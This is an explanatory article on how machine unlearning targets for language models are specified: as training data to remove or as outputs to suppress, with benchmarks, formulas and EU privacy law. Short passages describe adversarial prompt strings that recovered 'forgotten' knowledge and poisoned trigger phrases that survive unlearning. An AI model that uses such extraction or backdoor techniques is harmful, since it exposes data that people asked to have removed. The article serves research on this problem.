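# Specifying which facts an AI unlearning procedure should remove

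## What unlearning is and how its target is stated

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds or uses some of what it learned. Early research dealt with fairly simple systems such as image classifiers, but most current work concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Unlearning usually starts with a request in ordinary words, such as "forget my address", "forget this novel" or "forget how to make this toxin". Someone then has to turn the request into a target, a statement precise enough for an engineer to act on. The same request can reasonably be turned into different targets, which lead to different models.

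### How a fact gets into a model, and why someone might want it out

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model and slightly adjusts the parameters at each step to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them. Parameters that favour "Paris" after "The capital of France is" predict text better than parameters that don't, so after enough text the model completes the sentence correctly.

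Researchers can study how models learn facts by using text they control. The experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) use invented biographies, so a model can correctly predict something about a person only from what it acquired in training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a study of models pretrained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, measures recall of a fact against the number of times the model encountered it. It also reports that models usually don't learn facts in isolation, because sentences that never state a fact can still carry enough information for the model to answer a question about it. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge from training text to a model's internals, showed a model both gaining and losing facts during pretraining. Unlike this accidental forgetting, unlearning has a target.

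The first motive for unlearning was privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that models memorise personal information during pretraining. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is still disputed whether Article 17 applies to the contents of a trained model. Enforcement is also unsettled. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but the company later got the decision set aside in court, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). Copyright is another motive, and the same survey mentions the newspapers that are suing OpenAI and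 Microsoft over the use of their articles. Other requests concern dangerous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and some concern things the model learned that are false or out of date.

In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Ken Liu (2024) sorts these motives into two groups. In "access revocation", the data's owner wants it back and may reasonably want proof that it has been removed. In "model correction", a developer wants a safer or more accurate model and often doesn't need a formal guarantee. The motive therefore affects how strict the target has to be.

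### A grandmother and a database

Suppose a model correctly answers questions about an invented family in which Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, so Ana is Carla's grandmother. Someone asks that the model forget this last fact.

To remove a fact from a database, an engineer finds its row, deletes it and checks that it is gone. The right to erasure could work this way when Google, as Liu recalls, removed links from its search index on request. A model's parameters have no such rows, and Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one item in them. An engineer can treat the training dataset like a database, but only before training mixes its contents together. Removal is also hard because a fact can appear in many sources. Liu's example is the association "Biden is the US president", which appears in news reports, books, text messages and blog posts, so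 even listing its sources is hard.

The grandmother request is also difficult because the deleted fact can be inferred from others, a problem that arises in databases too. If an administrator deletes the row listing Ana as Carla's grandmother, but the table still lists Ana as Ben's mother and Ben as Carla's father, a two-step query recovers the fact. The administrator can see the remaining rows and decide what to do about them, but no one can be sure which other facts a language model holds or which of them it will combine.

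The family is invented, but published papers study the same problem. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a test set of family relations across four generations, with 48 rules for deducing one relation from others. The test set is synthetic because real knowledge bases contain few facts that follow from other facts in this way. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests the stored memories of AI assistants rather than model parameters. One of its request types targets a fact that nobody stated. For example, a user wants the assistant to drop the "inferred detail" of how long they have lived in their home, but the assistant can still work that out from the address and the moving date.

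### The usual objective

Since deletion isn't available, most methods train the model a little further. The engineer prepares two collections of examples. The forget set drives the removal, and might contain the question "Who is Carla's grandmother?" with the answer "Ana". The retain set holds examples on which the model should go on behaving as it did. A training program then searches for parameters θ that make the following quantity small:

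L(θ) = L_forget(θ; forget set) + λ · L_retain(θ; retain set), with λ ≥ 0

A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from some desired behaviour, and training lowers it. The forget loss falls as the model moves away from its old answers on the forget set, while the retain loss falls as the model gets closer to the behaviour the engineer wants to preserve. The weight λ sets how heavily worse performance on the retain set counts against forgetting, and at λ = 0 nothing in the formula protects the rest of the model.

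The forget loss and the retain loss can each be defined in more than one way. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define the forget loss as the ordinary prediction loss on a new response, such as "I don't know", so the model forgets by learning a different answer. Other methods make the old answer less likely without supplying a replacement. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe two common retain losses. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain examples, and the other penalises any difference between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original model's.

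Raising the retain weight λ does not always make forgetting worse. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn about fictitious authors and then have to forget some of them. Raising λ at first improved both general performance and the quality of forgetting, and only further increases made forgetting worse. Retention and forgetting can still conflict, however. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, trace which of a model's internal units matter for each dataset. Their scheme has to account for "conflict neurons", which carry the unwanted information and also support performance on the retain set, so editing them harms that performance and leaving them alone preserves the unwanted information.

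Three families of methods recur in the literature.

*Gradient ascent* trains the model on the forget set with the sign of the usual prediction loss flipped, so each step makes the recorded answer less likely. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that the procedure has no built-in stopping point, so further steps keep lowering that answer's probability and can quickly degrade the model well beyond the forget set.

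*Preference-based methods* adapt training on pairs of better and worse answers. The best known, negative preference optimization (NPO), uses only worse answers, which it takes from the forget set. NPO lowers each answer's probability with a strength that scales with σ(βr), where r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability, β is a positive constant and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. This strength fades once the answer has become much less likely than it was originally.

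*Representation methods* act on a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One such method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to one fixed random vector. Its retain term keeps the activations for retain-set text near their original values, which protects other material only to the extent that it resembles the retain set.

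An engineer's choice of algorithm does not establish what they were trying to remove. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at true removal and RMU as suppression, which means stopping certain outputs whether or not the knowledge is gone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression too, because neither guarantees a match with a model that never saw the data. The formula doesn't establish the target either, because it contains two datasets and a weight but no term for the request itself.

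### From request to test

The objective therefore comes in the middle of a longer sequence: request, target, forget set, changed model, test. Xu and colleagues divide the process into seven stages, each with a characteristic failure, such as an ambiguous target at the start, a recovery route that nobody tested, or the target's return after a later update. The shorter sequence is enough to show how each step can fail even when the others succeed.

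A request to forget something can describe several different targets. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, "Forget Stephen King" could refer to the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. The person asking about Ana might want the model to forget one sentence from a web page, to forget the relationship however it is worded, or to be unable to work it out. If the engineer picks the wrong reading, the result will be wrong even if the procedure works perfectly. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier research for often failing to define the boundary between what should be removed and what should be kept.

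If the engineer decides to remove the fact that Ana is Carla's grandmother in any wording, the forget set has to represent all those wordings, and a handful of questions about Carla's grandmother may well omit "Who is Ana's granddaughter?" The examples can also be ambiguous. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples from removing the whole class of material they came from, and the same set of examples could serve either purpose. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) isolates the choice of data by holding the unlearning procedure fixed and comparing ways of assembling the datasets.

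Unlearning can produce a bad model even when the forget set is good. Ren and colleagues give the example of a training sentence stating that the author of an imaginary book, *Watermelon on the Moon*, was born in 1988. Only a few tokens in the sentence carry the fact, but plain gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token, including those in "was born in", which harms the model's general English ability for no benefit. Updates are also often too weak or too narrow to remove the fact.

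Tests of unlearning can mislead in either direction. Many count unlearning as successful when the model fails to reproduce the reference answer. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model that refuses every question would score very well on such a measure, even though a model that had never seen the data might still give partly correct answers. Ren and colleagues cite experiments on TOFU in which a model that had apparently forgotten an answer produced it again when the prompt contained only part of the original question. In another set of experiments, attackers recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially optimised strings of characters to their prompts. But a stronger attack, which optimises the model's numerical inputs directly, can extract statements that the model never learned, and so make sound unlearning look like a failure.

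Evaluation results also depend on the choice of measures and test questions. Xu and colleagues discuss a comparison of several methods under matched conditions. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set suppressed the target strongly but scored poorly on privacy, because the result departed from the retrained reference. Dropping privacy from the combined score reversed the ranking of the same models in this method's favour. A test that draws its questions from the forget set also misses whatever that set omits. If nobody thought of the granddaughter question when preparing the examples, probably nobody will ask it afterwards.

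### Four readings of one request

The first link, from request to target, is where the main schools of thought divide. Take the request about Ana and Carla again.

If the target is training data, as Yoon and colleagues define it, unlearning means identifying the documents that taught the model that Ana is Carla's grandmother and trying to match the model that retraining without them would have produced. If the target is the model's output, the model must stop presenting Ana as Carla's grandmother, even if its parameters still encode the fact. This matches what Bogen and colleagues call targeted suppression. Hase, in *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, treats unlearning as rational belief revision. On that view, the model should give up the belief without adopting another in its place, which logicians call contraction, and should adjust related beliefs to fit. If the target is a subject area,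 it includes more than this one fact, perhaps everything about Ana's family, and the model should do badly on questions across all of it. The WMDP benchmark similarly checks for lower scores on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Even if each approach fully succeeds by its own standard, the four models may respond differently when asked who the mother of Carla's father is. If other documents still identify Ben's mother and Carla's father, the model without the training documents may well answer "Ana", which would be legitimate. The output-restricted model's answer depends on whether the restriction covers that wording. The model with the revised belief should express doubt, because its belief in at least one of the two facts about Ben had to weaken. The model without the subject area can't identify Ben.

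## Defining the target as training data to be removed

The first reading of the request, that the model should match one retrained without certain documents, is also the oldest in the field. It does not address what counts as a "fact about Ana".

### The retraining definition

D is the training data, F is the set of documents in D that someone wants removed, and R is the rest of D. Under this definition, F is both the target and the forget set, which usually differ.

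Training involves chance. The program starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. For this reason the definition compares probability distributions over models, not single models. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every D and every F,

Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R).

Even an observer with unlimited computing power could not then tell whether a model had learned F and lost it or had never encountered F at all. Large models can rarely meet this standard, so most researchers settle for *approximate* unlearning, in which the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can give away about any one person's data. It requires that, for every set S of possible models,

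Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and that the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a property that 20% of retrained models have can turn up in at most about 22% of unlearned ones.

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can check this directly for a model with billions of parameters. Researchers compare the models' outputs instead. The paper also calls the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary", since any useful model whose training did not depend on F would be just as clean. In practice, almost everyone who applies the definition uses the model retrained on R as the reference.

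Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, credit the goal of a model that behaves as though it had never seen the data to Cao and Yang (2015). One early approach was to reduce the computation needed for retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, split the training data into shards, train one model on each and combine the models' predictions. Each example affects only one model, so the engineer can delete it by retraining that model alone. With twenty equal shards, a deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining, and the removal is exact. But the developer has to plan for it before training starts, and each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Georgiev and colleagues note that methods with guarantees for large neural networks tend to lose accuracy, require big changes to the training process,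 or both.

### The case for keeping the word for this alone

In a June 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only approximate equivalence to retraining without a precisely specified set of training data, F. They say that most of what language model researchers call unlearning depends on somebody's policy. For example, the training data doesn't determine whether a model that must forget how to make bombs should refuse only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. Nor does it determine whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

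The retraining question has an answer, which can be found by training a model without F and testing it, even if doing so is sometimes impractical. This is probably the view's main strength, because the answer also covers neighbouring facts. The unlearned model should contain the same facts as the reference model, so the engineer doesn't have to decide separately how far forgetting should spread. The definition also suits people who object to the use of their work. A novelist who never licensed her book for training can object to the training without minding that the model contains facts about her.

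Yoon and colleagues don't object to the other goals, but want them called suppression, editing, refusal, or "obfuscation" (confusing the model on chosen inputs). They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, as long as anyone claiming to have removed data compares the result with a retrained model. They class WMDP and RWKU (a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge) as tests of suppression because neither includes such a reference model.

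An obvious objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every request. Proponents of this definition reply that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach, and that researchers can use a stand-in, such as a copy of the model saved before F entered training, if they explain what it approximates. Others look for ways to certify unlearning without any reference model. The proponents' reply is a fair defence of the definition, but outsiders can still test a developer's claims about a very large model only through stand-ins.

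### Abilities that came from the data

Under this definition, unlearning can require a model to lose general skills, which many developers won't like. Suppose a company trains its model on mathematical solutions that a competitor's model wrote, without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The competitor demands that the company unlearn the solutions. If the model then refuses the original questions but still uses its improved skill to solve new problems, Yoon and colleagues say, the influence of the data may well remain. If a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model has to be worse by the same amount.

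A method that protects such an ability may be very useful, but on their account it is doing something other than machine unlearning.

The usual retain loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but under the retraining definition it should stay close to the reference model, which is retrained without the forget set F. The original and reference models can differ even on material that nobody asked to remove. Georgiev and colleagues observe that when the forget and retain sets contain similar examples, retraining without F can raise the loss on the remaining examples. A retain term that holds those losses down would preserve some of F's influence on the model.

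Some abilities that a model picks up from its data are unwanted. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples that make the model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. The victim wants the behaviour gone and doesn't much care whether the model can recite the planted examples. Retraining without those examples removes the behaviour, but existing unlearning methods often fail to do so, in experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite.

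### How far the loss should rise

Georgiev and colleagues call an example's loss under the reference model its target value. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose the original model gives "Ana" a probability of 0.9 when asked for the name of Carla's grandmother, a loss of about 0.1. A reference model that had never read about the family might still give "Ana" a probability of 0.05, because the name is common, so the target value would be about 3.0. Gradient ascent can overshoot this target and push the probability down to 0.00001, a loss of about 11.5. Such a low probability can even reveal the answer, because anyone who compares it with the probabilities of other common names can see which one the engineer tried to remove.

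The engineer would like to stop at 3.0 but can't find that value without retraining, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. Stopping early doesn't solve it, because different examples reach their target values at different times. When they tracked individual images while running SCRUB, a popular unlearning algorithm, the model's behaviour on many of them came close to that of retrained models and then moved away again as the algorithm kept running.

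Unlearning should barely raise a model's loss on some of the removed text. In a plainer account of the same work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a sentence from Harry Potter, "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". Many other books contain similar sentences, so a model never trained on Harry Potter might still complete it quite well.

Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning*, measured this with image classifiers. They tried to make a model forget 100 images from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and repeated the experiment for each class. A model retrained without the 100 images still classified 86.9% of them correctly on average, because it had learned the class from the remaining images. Training the original model to raise its loss on the 100 images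 cut that figure to 10.6%, and training it on random labels cut it to zero. Random labels would therefore rank first if the goal were zero accuracy, even though that method's result was furthest from the retrained model's.

Georgiev and colleagues try to predict the missing targets. They use data attribution, a family of techniques that estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. Subtracting the estimated contributions of F from the current output gives a guess at what the reference model would produce, and the engineer trains the model towards that guess:

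predicted output on x = current output on x − sum of the contributions to x of the examples in F

When the targets were the real outputs of retrained models, which an unlearning procedure wouldn't normally have, the final training took less than 5% of the computing needed for a full retraining. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well. Estimating only how each example affected the model's output on that same example wasn't enough, at least when the data to be removed contained related images, because similar examples reinforce one another.

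The experiments use fairly small image classifiers, and the comparison leaves out the one-off computation needed to produce the estimates. For CIFAR-10, this meant training between 1,000 and 40,000 separate models. An estimator that needed much less computation also worked, though less well. A developer of a large language model can't train a thousand copies of it, so the target value is very hard to obtain even though it is well defined.

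### An affordable reference model

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoid the cost of retraining by teaching a model new material and then trying to remove part of it. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. To keep the profiles varied, they fixed details such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions in advance. They then fine-tuned existing language models (trained them briefly on new material) on all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors.

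The reference model starts from the same existing model and learns only about the other authors. Because the authors are fictional, pretraining can't have taught the model anything about them, so the researchers need to repeat only the short second stage. That stage takes five passes through at most 4,000 short pairs, and all the experiments ran on two graphics cards.

To compare the unlearned model with the reference, Maini and colleagues calculate a "truth ratio" for each forgotten question:

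truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. The ratio tends to be low if a model has learned the fact. Rewording the correct answer matters because fine-tuning makes the exact sentence from the training data unusually probable. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares the whole spread of ratios from the two models and gives a p-value, which is low when the spreads clearly differ. For a model that had learned about all the authors and a reference that had never seen 20 of them, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

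None of the four methods tested, including gradient ascent, produced a p-value above 0.05 when the forget set covered two authors. Some runs on larger forget sets reached higher p-values, but the models that scored well had become unusable.

A model can pass TOFU's test while its parameters still carry the data's influence. The method of Prenkaj and colleagues leaves every original parameter unchanged and adds small gates that dampen certain internal units when a prompt resembles the forget set. It passes the test, with p-values above 0.05, but anyone with access to the model can remove the gates and recover the original model. Whether this counts as unlearning depends on whether the definition applies to outputs or to parameters. Yoon and colleagues allow distance to be measured on either.

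TOFU also makes this view look a little better than it would for most facts, which have more than one source. The authors it describes are invented, so the model can learn about them only from the TOFU data, and removing that data is nearly the same as removing the facts. Maini and colleagues compare this to the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

### One fact in three documents

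Suppose that a family blog, a local newspaper and a school newsletter all say that Ana is Carla's grandmother. The blogger asks the developer to remove the blog post, so F is the post. A model retrained without the post is still trained on the newspaper and the newsletter, so it answers "Ana" when asked who Carla's grandmother is, perhaps with a little less confidence. By the retraining definition, unlearning succeeds if the model still answers "Ana" and fails if it can no longer answer, because the remaining data supports the fact. If the newspaper and the newsletter later ask for their own articles to be removed, all three deletions succeed, but only the last removes the fact.

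The same thing happens with whole passages of text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) retrained language models from scratch, which usually takes too much compute for unlearning research. They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on about 34 billion tokens of web text. Then they gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 150,000 documents. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained again. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages exactly.

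Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a few of these passages, chosen at random, and found near-copies of every one. For example, a page on a genealogy site repeats the same paragraph with a different surname. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the set-up with OLMo-2-1B, also found many software licences and other boilerplate among the memorised text. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter, deleting every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, the share of completions fell to about 1%, and much of what remained was predictable material such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter removed almost a third of the training data, compared with about 0.05% for the word-for-word filter.

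A second experiment used passages too recent for the models to have seen. The researchers made 2,000 damaged copies of each passage, for instance by replacing many tokens with random ones, so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a passage exactly after fine-tuning on copies that each had about half their tokens replaced.

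Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a given text, since even retraining the model without that text, the ideal form of unlearning, did not stop it.

Yoon and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that it was never meant to guarantee the removal of facts or sentences. If the information also appears in data that the developer may use, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one *should* be able to give it, and anyone who wants the model to withhold it anyway is asking for a policy on outputs. This reply answers the charge that the definition is inconsistent, because the blogger asked for a post to be removed and it was.

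Defining the target as a set of training data, F, still requires judgement calls. An engineer can list F file by file, but the person making the request rarely can. A novelist who wants her book out of the model presumably means the pirated copies too, and perhaps the long extracts on fan sites, so someone has to decide how similar a text must be to belong in F. Experiments with filters show that a narrow F can leave most of the text's effect on the model in place, while a broad one can remove a great deal of unrelated text.

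### What European law asks to be erased

The right to erasure doesn't clearly support either side of this argument. Article 17 of the GDPR entitles a person to have "personal data concerning him or her" erased without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists withdrawn consent and unlawful processing among these grounds.

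The target here is information about a person, whoever wrote it down. If Carla makes a valid request about her family, F must include the newspaper report and the newsletter as well as the blog post, because they concern her just as much. Unlearning under the retraining definition then removes the fact, as long as the engineer has found every source and the model can't infer the fact from the remaining data.

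National authorities had no common position on how the GDPR applies to trained models when Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which keeps their approaches consistent, for an opinion. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the original training was unlawful.

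This test does not compare the model with a retrained reference model. After the blogger's request, the model in the example could match its reference perfectly and still tell any user who Carla's grandmother is, so the developer would struggle to call it anonymous with respect to Carla. Retraining, the data view's own procedure, is still an available remedy. According to the law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, an authority that finds unlawful processing during development might order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model. A regulator could therefore order a retraining that fully meets Yoon and colleagues' definition, then query the new model and find that it still gives out the information.

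## Defining the target as outputs the model must not give

On the second reading of Carla's request, the target is a set of outputs, whichever documents the fact came from. Carla objects to what people can learn from the model, so retraining does little for her if strangers can still use it to find out who her grandmother is. A fact encoded in the model's parameters can't embarrass or endanger anyone until it affects what the model produces. An engineer can test for the target outputs by asking the model questions, without finding the three documents or training a reference model.

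### Why removing data doesn't prevent an output

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of specific training data from suppressing specific content in a model's outputs. They argue that people often treat these as one goal, though achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Suppression can leave the information in the parameters, and a model may still be able to produce the content after the data's influence is removed. Duplicate documents are only part of the reason.

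Models also generalise, so one that has learned what phone numbers look like may generate a particular person's number even after the developer has removed every document containing it. A real example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data includes personal photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears but no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces an image that a court might find too similar to the original.

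Sometimes the user supplies information that the model lacks. Suppose a developer retrains a model without a patient's records but keeps the records of people who resemble her. If a user types in her address and age, the model may produce a correct guess about her health by combining those details with what it learned from the other records.

An output target is therefore hard to convert into a list of data to delete. In Bogen and colleagues' example, deleting every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would probably miss photographs of people in costume, but deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far too much.

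Most unlearning methods for generative models aim to suppress certain outputs. Some train the model further, and others leave it unchanged and put a filter between it and the user. A filter must recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole still needs information about him. A system that withholds private facts may likewise have to store a list of them.

### A precedent from search engines

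European law had already accepted this kind of target for search engines. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that a Google search for his name led to an old newspaper notice about the auction of his property over social security debts. EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain* recounts that he first asked the newspaper to stop showing the notice, but it refused.

The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2014 judgment in *Google Spain SL. v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, a search engine must, on request, remove links to pages about a person from the results of a search on that person's name. The pages can stay online, and other searches can still lead to them. The court balanced privacy against the public's interest in the information, so a person with a role in public life may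 have a weaker claim.

The judgment restricts one kind of output, a link, in response to one kind of query, a name. In 2019 the same court considered who must not see the link. Bogen and colleagues explain that Google had to drop such links from its versions for EU member states, but not worldwide. The court accepted measures that at least "seriously discourage" users in those countries from reaching the links, even if access remained possible.

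A language model, by contrast, composes each answer afresh and can express the same fact in countless ways.

### Wording and the facts it carries

Whether all those wordings matter depends on the request. A publisher may care only about copied sentences, whereas Carla cares about the fact however it is worded. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning, tests the two targets separately. It measures "verbatim memorization" by giving the model the start of a passage from the forget set and comparing its continuation with the real one. It measures "knowledge memorization" by asking the model questions about the passage. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how many words the model's text shares, in the same order, with the correct text.

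One experiment used BBC articles too recent for the original model to have seen. After training on them, the model scored 58.4 for verbatim text and 63.9 for knowledge. NPO with a retain term cut the verbatim score to 1.2, far below the reference model's 20.8. But the knowledge score fell only to 54.6, compared with 33.1 for the reference model. On the Harry Potter books, the Who's Harry Potter method lowered the verbatim score from 99.8 to 18.0 but the knowledge score only from 59.4 to 55.7. Plain gradient ascent reduced both scores to zero on both collections, but it also reduced the score on the retain set to zero.

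Newer methods may do better, but the distinction is still useful. It doesn't quite match the difference between copyright and privacy. US copyright protects expression, not facts, so a newspaper can't use it to stop a model from reporting what happened. Bogen and colleagues point out that copyright also covers more than exact copies. Courts ask whether the output is "substantially similar" to the original, and there is no formula for deciding that.

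### The formal version

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, write the target as a limit on probabilities. For every query x and every fact k on the list of things to forget, the changed model must satisfy

Pr[response to x is in Y(k)] ≤ ε

where Y(k) is the set of responses that reveal k, and ε is a small tolerance. The model's abilities apart from the listed facts should stay about the same.

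The tolerance ε applies to each response, so the risk grows with repeated attempts. If ε is 0.001 and the model's answers are independent, someone who asks a thousand times could have a 63% chance of getting the fact at least once.

"Every query" is too broad if taken literally. A user could type "Ana is Carla's grandmother" and ask for a French translation. A correct translation reveals the fact, so a model could satisfy the formula only by failing to translate the sentence. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by counting a response as a leak only if it contains information that the question alone doesn't reveal.

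A few direct questions are too narrow a test, because a model may still reveal the same fact when asked indirectly. The TOFU benchmark includes an invented Taiwanese writer, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. When Kim and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to a Llama model and asked about her father's profession, the model produced gibberish. When they asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", it answered correctly. Across indirect questions like this, RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7% relative to the original model. ECO, which disrupts prompts that a classifier flags as sensitive, reduced them by 11.2%. Whoever specifies the target has to decide which questions it covers, perhaps by treating all questions that ask for the same thing as one class.

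"Revealing" needs a definition too. Kim and colleagues have another language model, GPT-4o, decide whether an output reveals the fact, but a judge still needs a rule for lucky guesses. A model that has never read about the family might still give "Ana" a probability of 0.05, which would exceed a limit of 0.01. Yes-or-no facts are harder still, because a model that guesses at random whether someone has a certain illness is right half the time. To stay below a small ε, it would have to decline to answer or nearly always answer wrongly, and reliably wrong answers would reveal the right one.

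The formula also treats each response separately, so it allows the model to name Ben's mother in one answer and Carla's father in another.

### Where the probability goes

The formula restricts what the model may output but does not specify what it should output instead. This is a practical problem because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so training that makes one answer less likely must make others more likely.

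Suppose the original model answers the question about Carla's grandmother with "Ana" 60% of the time, "Her grandmother is Ana" 25% of the time, "Ben's mother, Ana" 10% of the time, and something else 5% of the time. If training reduces the probability of the first answer to zero and the others keep their proportions, the two rewordings rise to 62.5% and 25%, so the model still reveals the fact 87.5% of the time. Gradient ascent can make this worse because each step tends to add the most probability to the alternatives that were already most likely.

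Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU. Asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the original model said that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the answer was "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20. By those measures the unlearning had gone well, but the model still said that she writes in English.

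To see whether this was an isolated case, Li and colleagues sampled a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A language model then judged how close the answers were in meaning to those that unlearning was supposed to remove. The top 20% were the closest. The NPO model's answers were slightly less close, but closer than the middle group and considerably closer than a retrained model's.

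The researchers also tracked the probability of each group during unlearning. Both gradient ascent and NPO made the most probable group more likely at first. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so badly that it answered one question by repeating "always", while NPO continued to favour the rewordings.

Their remedy also makes the model forget its own most confident answers. One version lowers the probability of the likeliest next tokens along with the recorded one, and the other samples whole answers and adds them to the forget set. Both made the rewordings less likely and got better ratings from the judge. On a combined score for forgetting and general ability, the version that samples whole answers reached 0.61 on the one-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for retraining. The gain is small, but the score may not measure the problem very well, since NPO already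 matched the retrained model on its forgetting component, at 0.58.

### What to answer instead

Even if training suppresses every rewording, the developer still has to choose what the model should say instead. One option is the answer a retrained model would give, but an output target was meant to avoid the need for such a reference model. The other main options are a refusal, "I don't know" and a false answer.

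A refusal is easy to test for, but it can reveal that somebody asked for a fact to be removed, as when a model will discuss everyone's grandmother except Carla's. Kim and colleagues also found that a model trained to prefer refusals to its old answers leaked less but lost much of its general usefulness. This is evidence against that way of training refusals but not against refusals in general, since a filter that refuses only when it detects a leak might avoid the damage.

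Answering "I don't know" reveals less, at least if the model also gives that answer about other obscure people. But the answer is misleading if the parameters still encode the fact. It can also stand out, because a model that never learned the fact may well guess.

Kim and colleagues chose to replace forbidden facts with false answers. In their system, the original model is unchanged and drafts a response. A search tool then finds facts on the forbidden list that resemble the draft, and a small add-on checks for a leak and rewrites the draft if necessary. The system reduced leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%, far more than RMU or ECO did, and its answers remained fluent. But its answers can contradict each other. In the paper's illustration, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a "renowned artist" in one answer and a chef in another.

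This matters little for an invented author, but for a real person the system would replace a true statement with a made-up one. Bogen and colleagues note that even an incorrect inference about someone's health may violate their privacy, and that false outputs can cause other harms. González would probably not have been satisfied if Google had replaced the notice about his debts with a false story about him.

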